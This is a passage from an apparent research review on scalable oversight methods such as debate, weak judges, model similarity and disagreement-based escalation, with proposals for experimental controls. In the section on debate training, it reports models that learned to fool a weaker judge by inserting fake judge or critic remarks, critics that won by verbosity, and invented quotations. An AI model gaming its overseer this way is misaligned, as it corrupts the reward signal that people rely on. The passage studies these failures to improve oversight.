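As with discussion among agents, this trade-off raises accuracy only if the strong model is wrong often enough. Suppose an opponent makes the judge reject 30 percentage points more of the wrong answers and 5 points more of the right ones. The opponent then raises the judge's average accuracy only if the strong model is right less than about 86% of the time. With a better model, the opponent lowers accuracy, but a developer may accept this if accepting wrong answers does more harm in training than rejecting right ones.

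*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models and a harder baseline. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2. In the debates, a second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline, open consultancy, had no critic. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

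| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain over open consultancy | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

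The first figure falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, but it remains statistically significant. These results are good counterexamples to the view that debate needs a hidden text. A critic can point to an input on which a program fails, and the judge can check that input even if it would never have found it alone. The gain also held after a control for computation. For the first pair, Elasky and colleagues report that a second independent consultant added only 2.1 points, which was not significant. One critique was enough, since rebuttals added no measurable improvement.

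Debate helped only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising correct solutions. In Gorbett and Jana's multiple-choice test, by contrast, the size of the second model's lead barely mattered. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judges scored within 3 points of the critic after reading its criticism. A developer who cared only about accuracy could therefore have dropped the judge and used the critic's verdict, as the capability view would predict. The judge is useful when the developer can't trust the critic, and it then matters whether the judge checks the criticism. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the judges tended to summarise the criticism.

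Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited also contained the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, in which debate succeeded more often than three other oversight games at the same gap in strength. All four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Persuasive falsehoods

A debater wins by convincing the judge, and the most convincing argument may be false. Irving and colleagues raised this worry themselves, noting that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that training a model to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive.

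Khan and colleagues offer the best evidence against the worry that persuasive models will mislead a weaker judge. They made models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than it helped the other side. But the judge became less accurate with more persuasive consultants, which argue for an answer without an opponent. Both results come from questions about stories, where the honest side could quote the text.

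*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about debate. Its debaters had to keep to prescribed facts, citations and conclusions, while a separate plan controlled how each speech connected them. Defenders of debate can reply that an honest debater may exploit the same biases, so neither side gains an advantage. But if presentation decides the outcome, the judge is no longer choosing by the evidence, and debate is not clearly better than guessing.

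Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people and models on little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims, without a hidden text or a tool for checking quotations. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

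This is encouraging for tasks with no verified quotations, but it is weaker evidence for opposition than the two changes suggest, because the debate group happened to start 10 points lower. The two groups' final scores differ by only 9 points, which could easily be chance with roughly 90 and 80 people in the groups.

Some model judges scored higher after reading the debates, and others scored lower. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what it would have scored by guessing. A judge that can't tell which of two fluent arguments is better can do worse after reading them than it would by answering alone.

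These experiments used models without further training, but the original proposal was about training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the Flash model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

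Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. More training can't explain the critic's advantage, because it made the model without a critic less accurate.

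The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early runs with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will normally produce this behaviour unless developers restrict the players. A limit of up to 150 words prevented it but leaves little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made this weaker judge more reliable. These results all concern problems with a definite answer, and the researchers warn that judges may find sound arguments much harder to recognise on questions of value.

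### Shared blind spots

If two copies of a model hold the same false belief, a critic that is free to agree probably will. Elasky and colleagues found that their critics mostly made this kind of mistake, approving wrong solutions more often than they invented faults in correct ones. Assigning the copies opposite sides guarantees that one defends the right answer, but that copy may have no good argument for it.

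The judge can share the mistake as well. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel and colleagues (2025), examines this with a similarity measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

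Accurate models often agree simply because they are both right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of a set of four-option questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% and would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, they exceed this by 14.7 points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a similarity of 0.42. CAPA also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so it can register near agreement.

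Goel and colleagues had models grade the answers of many other models. One judge, Gemma-2-27B, graded 38 models ranging from 135 million to 72 billion parameters. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge can't be expected to catch a mistake it would have made itself, so choosing the most capable judge is not always enough, particularly if it comes from the same family as the model it grades.

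Differences between models also matter when a weak model supervises a strong one by labelling its training data. Suppose the strong model can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and the weak one 70. If the weak model's 70 all lie within the strong model's 80, its labels give the strong model no new correct answers. If 15 of them lie outside, the strong model could in principle learn to answer 95. Goel and colleagues found that such complementary knowledge accounts for an important part of what strong models gain from weak supervisors. This supports the disagreement view, since the gain can't come from the supervisor being more capable.

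They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which fits the rise in matching errors that Kim and colleagues measured. If the trend continues, judges will miss more of the remaining errors at the same time as people become less able to find them. Faulty answer keys may inflate this trend too.

An obvious remedy is to use debaters or judges from different developers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 as experts and used weaker models, such as GPT-4o-mini, as judges. A procedure in which the experts worked together to resolve their disagreement beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. But both procedures paired models from different developers, so the comparison doesn't show whether different models help a judge more than copies of the same model do.

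Carro and colleagues varied the judges instead. They prompted some judges to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one, and let panels discuss each debate. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels drawn from five different models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. In the panels of copies, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, and less likely in the mixed panels.

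This supports using different models as judges, but the mixed panels also had members with varied personas and were already more accurate before the debate began. Claude Sonnet 4 may also be unusually poor at this kind of discussion. Testing panels of copies of each of the other four models would show whether mixing models made the difference.

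## Experiments that separate the explanations

When studies compare a mixed team with a team of copies, the two teams usually differ in how capable their best and average members are, in cost, and in how often their members fail together. To separate the explanations, a researcher has to change one of these and keep the others fixed.

### One adjudicator, four conditions

Kim kept the adjudicator and the questions fixed and varied only the candidate answers that the adjudicator read. The adjudicator, GPT-5.6 Luna, answered 200 questions from FRAMES under four conditions: with no candidate answers, with one candidate answer and two empty slots in its prompt, with the same answer in all three slots, and with answers from three different models. For the two conditions that used a single model's answer, Kim averaged the results over the three models that could supply it. The adjudicator saw only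 final answers, without the reasoning behind them.

| What the adjudicator received | Weaker panel | Stronger panel |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One answer | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| One answer, three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Answers from three models | 41.5% | 62.0% |

The stronger panel (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) produced a gain of 15.5 points. When the control is the one-answer condition, 8.8 of those points come from seeing one answer and 6.7 from also seeing the other two models' answers. When the control is the repeated answer, 12.2 points come from the one answer and 3.3 from the other two models' answers.

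Neither 6.7 nor 3.3 measures the effect of diversity, because an adjudicator that reads three answers instead of one has more chances to see a right one. It also always sees the best model's answer, which appears in only a third of the one-answer trials. In a separate evaluation, Gemini scored 61.5% by itself, Grok 52.0% and Sonnet 50.0%. An adjudicator that copied Gemini would therefore come within about half a point of 62.0%, so one capable model could account for nearly the whole gain. Showing the adjudicator only Gemini's answer would test this.

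The repeated answer is a poor control for a different reason. The adjudicator may treat three identical answers as three models agreeing, so the effect of repetition depends on whether the answer is right. In an exploratory breakdown, repeating a right answer from the stronger panel raised accuracy by 5.8 points compared with showing it once, while repeating a wrong answer from the weaker panel lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. The stronger models' answers were right 54.5% of the time and the weaker models' 21%, which probably explains why repetition helped with the stronger panel and hurt with the weaker one.

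With the weaker panel (Solar Mini 4, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), the adjudicator scored lower than it did unaided in every condition. Adding the second and third models lowered accuracy by 3.7 points compared with one answer, but raised it by 2.7 points compared with the repeated answer. A researcher could therefore use the same data to report that diversity hurts or that it helps, depending on the control. On the other set of questions, Kim found that two different answers had a 9.3-point advantage over one answer shown twice, but only a 1.0-point advantage over one answer shown once, with an uncertainty interval from −2.3 to +4.7. The choice of control therefore explains most of the 9.3-point advantage.

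The experiment can't separate capability from computation either, because the stronger models could write up to 16 times as many tokens as the adjudicator, whose limit was 4,096. With the larger limit, the adjudicator might have closed part of the gap on its own.

### Two controls for escalation

Kim's adjudicator read candidate answers to every question, but if a system sends its adjudicator only the questions on which models disagree, a researcher also has to test whether those are the right questions to send. In the 1,000-question example, model A alone scores 87%, and the system scores 92% by sending the 200 contested questions to an adjudicator. Suppose the adjudicator solves each question from scratch and would get 900 of the 1,000 right. It gets 160 of the contested questions right, so it must get 740 of the other 800.

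One control sends the adjudicator 200 questions chosen at random and keeps A's answer on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

0.8 × 87% + 0.2 × 90% = 87.6%.

The other control is the adjudicator alone, at 90%. Together they give three differences:

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random escalation − A alone | 0.6 points | Using a better model on an arbitrary fifth of the questions |
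| Escalating disagreements − random escalation | 4.4 points | Choosing those questions by disagreement |
| Escalating disagreements − adjudicator alone | 2.0 points | Keeping the answers that A and B share |

The last difference comes entirely from the 800 uncontested questions, where A and B's shared answer is right 760 times and the adjudicator's answer is right 740 times. The adjudicator's capability can't explain this advantage, because the system gains it by not calling the adjudicator on these questions.

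The two controls can support different explanations. If the adjudicator got 780 of the uncontested questions right instead of 740, it would score 94% alone, 2 points more than the system. Disagreement would still be a good way to choose which questions to escalate, since choosing them at random would give only 88.4%. But the system would be useful only if it were cheaper than running the adjudicator on every question.

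If the adjudicator reads A's and B's answers, the experiment also needs to test it on the same questions without them. Suppose it gets 160 contested questions right with the answers and 140 without. Reading the answers then accounts for 20 more correct questions, and the rest of the improvement over A comes from the adjudicator's own work.

### Why the contributions don't add up

The example also shows that two explanations can together account for a gain. Suppose a weaker adjudicator answers 80% of all questions correctly, including 110 of the contested ones, the same number as A.

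| | 200 random questions | 200 contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker adjudicator | 85.6% | 87.0% |
| Stronger adjudicator | 87.6% | 92.0% |

Choosing questions by disagreement adds 1.4 points with the weaker adjudicator and 4.4 with the stronger one. Upgrading the adjudicator adds 2.0 points on random questions and 5.0 on contested ones. Together, the two changes add 6.4 points, which is 3.0 more than the sum of their separate gains of 1.4 and 2.0. Those 3.0 points require both a well-chosen question and an adjudicator able to answer it, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. Researchers should therefore test all four combinations instead of changing one factor at a time from a single baseline.

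### Random escalation in published work

Random escalation is easy to test if researchers already have both models' answers to every question, because they can calculate its expected accuracy from the two averages, as in the example. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) reports the numbers needed to make a similar estimate for a debate system that classifies relations between arguments. Debating every item changed 249 answers for the better and 236 for the worse, a net gain of 13, so debating a random 14% of the items would gain about two answers. The system instead debated the 14% on which its deciding agent was least confident, and any gain well above two answers must come from that choice of items. Changes were mostly improvements where confidence was low, while 62% of the changes made at high confidence were for the worse.

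A literature search, which was not exhaustive, found no study that escalates whole questions when different models give different answers and compares this with escalating questions at random. Gorbett and Jana's experiments with a verifier's surprise come closest because their score implies a random baseline, but measuring surprise doesn't involve comparing two answers. Other studies have used random escalation with related signals.

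In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested disagreement between versions of one small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They ran it on 8,398 multiple-choice questions and sent some to the larger Qwen3-1.7B. One signal was disagreement with a copy whose weights were rounded to fewer bits. Another was disagreement between the model's answers when the options were reordered. The table gives the accuracy after sending 20% of the questions to the larger model.

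| How the system chose the questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No escalation | 49.5% |
| At random | 53.0% |
| By the small model's own uncertainty | 53.9% |
| By disagreement with the rounded copy | 54.7% |
| By disagreement after reordering the options | 56.7% |
| Larger model on every question | 67.5% |

Using reordered options to choose which questions to escalate more than doubled the gain from choosing at random. But it requires a second run on every question, which costs more than sending a fifth of the questions to the larger model. The model's own uncertainty is available at no extra cost, so for the same total cost the system could have used it to escalate 51% of the questions and reached 61.3%. A fair test of disagreement must therefore match the total cost as well as the share of questions escalated.

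In the 1,000-question example, escalating on disagreement still does better under this stricter test. Detecting disagreement requires 1,000 runs of model B. If the adjudicator costs five times as much per question as B, the same money would pay for 200 more random escalations, which would raise the random control only to 88.2%. If the two cost the same, the developer could run the adjudicator on every question and get 90%, still less than the 92% from escalating on disagreement.

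*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) escalates a judge's less confident verdicts to a stronger judge and compares this with escalating verdicts at random. Some questions are more expensive than others, so matching the two versions on average cost per call would be inexact. The paper matches them on dollars spent instead. Random escalation reached 89.0%, less than escalation based on confidence.

Using a judge's confidence to decide which cases go to a stronger model may add little over choosing them at random. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tests a small model that checks whether documents support a claim and passes uncertain cases to a stronger one. Choosing by confidence beat random choice at all six budgets tested, by 0.65 to 2.51 points, but the lead exceeded the uncertainty of random choice at only one. With 30.9% of the claims escalated at random, the system scored 73.36 at less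 than a third of the cost of the stronger model alone, which scored 73.83. Most of the saving therefore came from using the small model often, regardless of which claims it handled.

In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), escalating items at random did about as well as choosing them by confidence, but the system escalated between 92% and 100% of the items. At such high shares the two methods pick almost the same items, so their results can hardly differ. Comparing a method with random escalation is most informative when the system escalates a small share of items. Escalating by disagreement could run into the same problem on hard questions. The cascade in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) sends a question to four models when two cheap ones disagree, which happened on 3% of the GSM8K problems but on 60–70% of the questions in two much harder sets.

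Replacing tokens where two models disagree has given higher accuracy than replacing tokens at random. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a model trained to reason replaces some of the tokens that a small base model writes. Replacing about 4% of the tokens, chosen mainly by where the two models disagreed, gave an average accuracy of 29.1%, while replacing a random 25% gave 26.4%. The advantage is large, but choosing a token early in a solution is different from deciding which of many questions needs a second opinion.

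### Is disagreement just a sign of difficulty?

If disagreement beats random choice, that may be only because it identifies hard questions, which a single model's uncertainty might find as well. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a training study that controls for this. It compares training prompts on which several judges' scores differ most with random prompts and with prompts that have the same initial scores but weren't selected for disagreement. An escalation experiment could similarly compare contested questions with questions that are just as hard for model A but on which A and B agree. Such a control needs known answers, so it suits research but not a working system.

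Disagreement with a stronger model can also carry information that difficulty doesn't. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, start from the fact that escalating a question is worthwhile only if the stronger model is more likely to be right than the weak answer already given. They estimate this difference without known answers by treating the strong model's own spread of answers as if it were the truth. The chance that the strong model is right then becomes the chance that two of its answers match, and the chance that the weak answer is right becomes the chance that the strong model would give it too. The difference between the two is

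P(strong answer ≠ weak answer) − P(two strong answers differ).

If the strong model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the weak model always gives a third answer, the score is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. If the strong model gives ten answers equally often and the weak model gives one of those ten, the score is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The models usually disagree in both cases, but only the question in the first case is worth escalating.

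When the system could escalate at most 40% of the questions, this score did better than ranking questions by the weak model's true chance of being wrong. That ranking identifies hard questions perfectly but doesn't show which ones the strong model can solve. The result supports using disagreement to choose which questions to escalate, but it doesn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of capability. The score works best when the strong model is usually right, so much of its value depends on that model's knowledge.

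### Six tests

A full experiment would run the system of interest and then change it in six ways, on the same questions each time.

Researchers would first replace the group's members with copies of the best single model, using the same amount of computation and recording the resources that PACE distinguishes. Next, they would compare groups whose members are equally accurate but share more or fewer errors. Chen's matched-quality test, where mixing led by 2.7 points, is close to this. But a mixed group and repeated answers from one model differ in more than how much their errors overlap, so researchers would do better to build several mixed groups from a large pool of models.

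The researchers would next run two baselines, random escalation and the adjudicator alone. An adjudicator weaker than the members is easy to beat on its own, so open consultancy is the more informative baseline in that case. The researchers would then try a weaker and a stronger adjudicator while keeping the members' answers fixed. The adjudicator should see every question in this test, so that the researchers can compare its effect where the members agree and where they disagree.

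The last test replaces one member of the team with either of two models. Both are more accurate than every current member, and they are equally accurate, but one mostly shares the remaining members' errors while the other fails on different questions. With only one replacement, researchers couldn't tell whether its accuracy or its different errors had helped. The test replaces a member rather than adding one so that the team stays the same size. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) adds the strongest agent to a team of three in one condition, which changes both the team's size and its best member.

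The table gives the prediction of each explanation in its pure form, as if the other two contributed nothing.

| Test | Disagreement | Capability | Computation | Which two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the best model replace the members, at matched computation | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same or rises | Accuracy stays about the same | Capability and computation |
| Members have equal accuracy but share fewer errors | Accuracy rises | No change | No change | Capability and computation |
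| Random questions replace contested ones, at matched cost | Accuracy falls | Little change | Little change | Capability and computation |
| The adjudicator works alone, with one run | System does better | System does no better | System does better | Disagreement and computation |
| A stronger adjudicator replaces the first, at matched computation | Accuracy rises only where members disagree | Accuracy also rises where members share an error | Little change | None |
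| A more accurate member joins, with shared or different errors | Only the member with different errors helps | Both help equally | Neither helps | None |

The first three tests can support or weaken the disagreement explanation, but they can't distinguish capability from computation. The fourth can, because only the capability explanation predicts that the system will do no better than one run of the adjudicator. Computation is the likely cause if copies match the mixed system and the adjudicator alone does worse, while capability is the likely cause if the adjudicator alone does just as well. If the adjudicator gets as much computation as the whole system, the computation explanation also predicts no gain, so the test no longer separates the two.

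Some of these predictions may not separate the explanations. A defender of the computation view could reply that extra computation helps most on hard questions, so escalating random questions should do worse than escalating those the models disagree on. Researchers would then need the control for difficulty to tell the two views apart. A defender of the capability view could similarly say that a strong model's advantage is greatest where weaker models disagree. Researchers should therefore write down how large a difference each explanation predicts before they see the results.

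### Tests with copies and new members

Published experiments cover parts of this design. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), three runs of one model judged reasoning written by other models and discussed their verdicts, with the same model as moderator. GPT-OSS-120B's score rose by 13.0 points to 82.3, and Qwen3.6-27B's rose from 60.7 to 72.5, so a large gain didn't require a jury of different models. But the weaker model's jury still scored 9.8 points below the stronger model's, so the extra computation didn't close the gap in capability.

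*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) found almost the opposite. On 42 tasks, judges compared each system's answer with a single answer from Claude Opus. When a judge chose the best answer from a mixed team of models, that answer won 81% of the comparisons after a statistical correction. The best answer from a team of Opus copies won 51%, about the same as chance. Independent judges couldn't tell the copies' answers apart in any of 756 comparisons.

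The results may conflict because the tasks differ. If copies of a model write nearly identical essays, a judge can't improve the result by choosing between them. On mathematics problems, copies often reach different answers, and Ma and Zhang found that when the vote was wrong, the right answer was often among them. The mixed team's result is also less certain than it looks, because some of the same judging influenced both the selection and the score. With fully independent judges, the effects were in the same direction but 53–67% smaller.

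Maryanskyy and colleagues also found that adding the weaker Claude Haiku to a strong mixed team was associated with better results at lower cost. The capability view wouldn't predict this. But they hadn't planned the comparison in advance, so the finding needs a separate test.

### Tests with a different adjudicator

Maryanskyy and colleagues' model makes a clear prediction about adjudicators. It measures an adjudicator by *s*, which is 0 for one that picks members at random and 1 for one that always finds the best answer. A mixed team beats its best member if *s* exceeds

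*s** = (best member − average member) / (oracle accuracy − average member).

In the 1,000-question example, this is (87 − 85)/(94 − 85), or 22%. The adjudicator has to cover 22% of the distance from random picking to perfect picking, which means choosing correctly on 61% of the 180 questions that only one model gets right. If researchers kept the same team and improved only the adjudicator, mixing should change from harmful to helpful at this point. Maryanskyy and colleagues compared picking an answer, voting and writing a combined answer, which differ in more than quality, so they didn't vary the adjudicator's ability alone.

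Kim changed the adjudicator while keeping the candidates' answers fixed. The answers came from one model that had read three different packets of documents. Replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with Qwen3-32B changed the measured effect of the candidates by 12.6 points on FRAMES and 11.0 points on the other benchmark, but the two adjudicators also had different settings for reasoning and randomness. In the same experiment, Luna scored 47.2% on FRAMES from the candidates' answers, 65.6% from the documents and 65.7% from both, so the answers added almost nothing once Luna could read the documents.

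The best method can also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* kept the same two experts and changed the judge. Having the experts resolve their disagreement together beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but was 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate with two stronger judges. Testing with only one judge could therefore have made either method look better.

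A weak judge can also contribute to a panel. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored proposed strategies, and the system used the scores to assign each task to an agent. For programming, removing the smallest judge lowered the success rate by 2.9 points, more than removing any other. This supports the disagreement view, because the smallest judge wasn't the best on its own. But removing a judge also reduces the number of scores, so the right comparison would have replaced the smallest judge with a second copy of a larger one.

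### Separate questions for choosing and testing

All these tests depend on choosing the best single model fairly. Choosing it on the test questions favours the baseline, as in the earlier example of equally good models, while tuning the combined system on them favours the system. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) reports an example of the second problem, using a method that blends the scores of a small and a large judge. On the questions used to tune it, the blend scored 83.2%, compared with 81.5% for eight runs of the large judge. On separate questions, it scored 80.2% and did worse than the eight runs. Researchers should therefore use one set of questions to choose the best model, measure error overlap and set the threshold for escalation, and another to compare the systems.

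The second set often has to be larger than researchers expect, because two good systems are both right or both wrong on most questions. On the science questions in Li, Guo and colleagues' experiment, the gated system and the vote over nine answers differed in correctness on 14 of 180. The gated system was right on nine of these and the vote on five. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the researchers would need about 1,200 questions.

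### Uncertainty over models

Adding more questions doesn't help if the result depends on which models were used. Kim calculates intervals by resampling questions, as do Khan and T. These intervals show how much the result might change with other questions of the same kind, but not with other models.

Suppose the true gain from mixing varies between teams with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the limited number of questions adds an uncertainty of 2 points. Testing one team would leave an uncertainty of √(3² + 2²), or 3.6 points, about the average gain across teams. Ten times as many questions would reduce it only to 3.1. Testing nine separate teams on the original questions would reduce it to 2.2 or less.

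This calculation requires the teams to be independent. Fifteen models can form 455 different teams of three, but each model belongs to 91 of them, so one unusually good or bad model can affect many results. Treating the teams as 455 independent observations would make the uncertainty look much too small. Researchers can avoid this by resampling individual models and rebuilding the teams each time.

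*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) ran debates with 23 small models and compared the results model by model. Debate beat a single run by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks, and chance variation between models can't easily explain those gains. But debate had no advantage over a vote among nine separate answers with the same budget. Because it comes from 23 models, this result is stronger evidence for the computation view than the same result from one model would be.

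### Enough shared failures to count

Tests of error overlap need many questions that every member gets wrong, and good models produce few of them. Suppose one group fails together on 5% of questions and another on 2.5%. With 400 separate questions for each group, the expected counts are 20 and 10. The difference of 10 has a standard error of about √(20 + 10), or 5.5, so random variation could easily obscure it. With 1,600 questions each, the expected counts are 80 and 40, and the difference is almost four times its standard error. Chen's mathematics test had only 17 shared failures among 67 models. That is enough to show that such failures occur but too few to compare similar groups.

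With so few failures, researchers can and should read every one and remove those caused by wrong answer keys or faulty grading. Grading can also distort the other comparisons. When people checked 60 of the automatic grader's decisions in Kim's study, they judged 26 answers correct, but the grader had rejected 10 of these, mostly because of different wording. It had accepted no wrong answers. If the adjudicator's wording differs from the answer key more often in one condition, that condition will look less accurate than it is.
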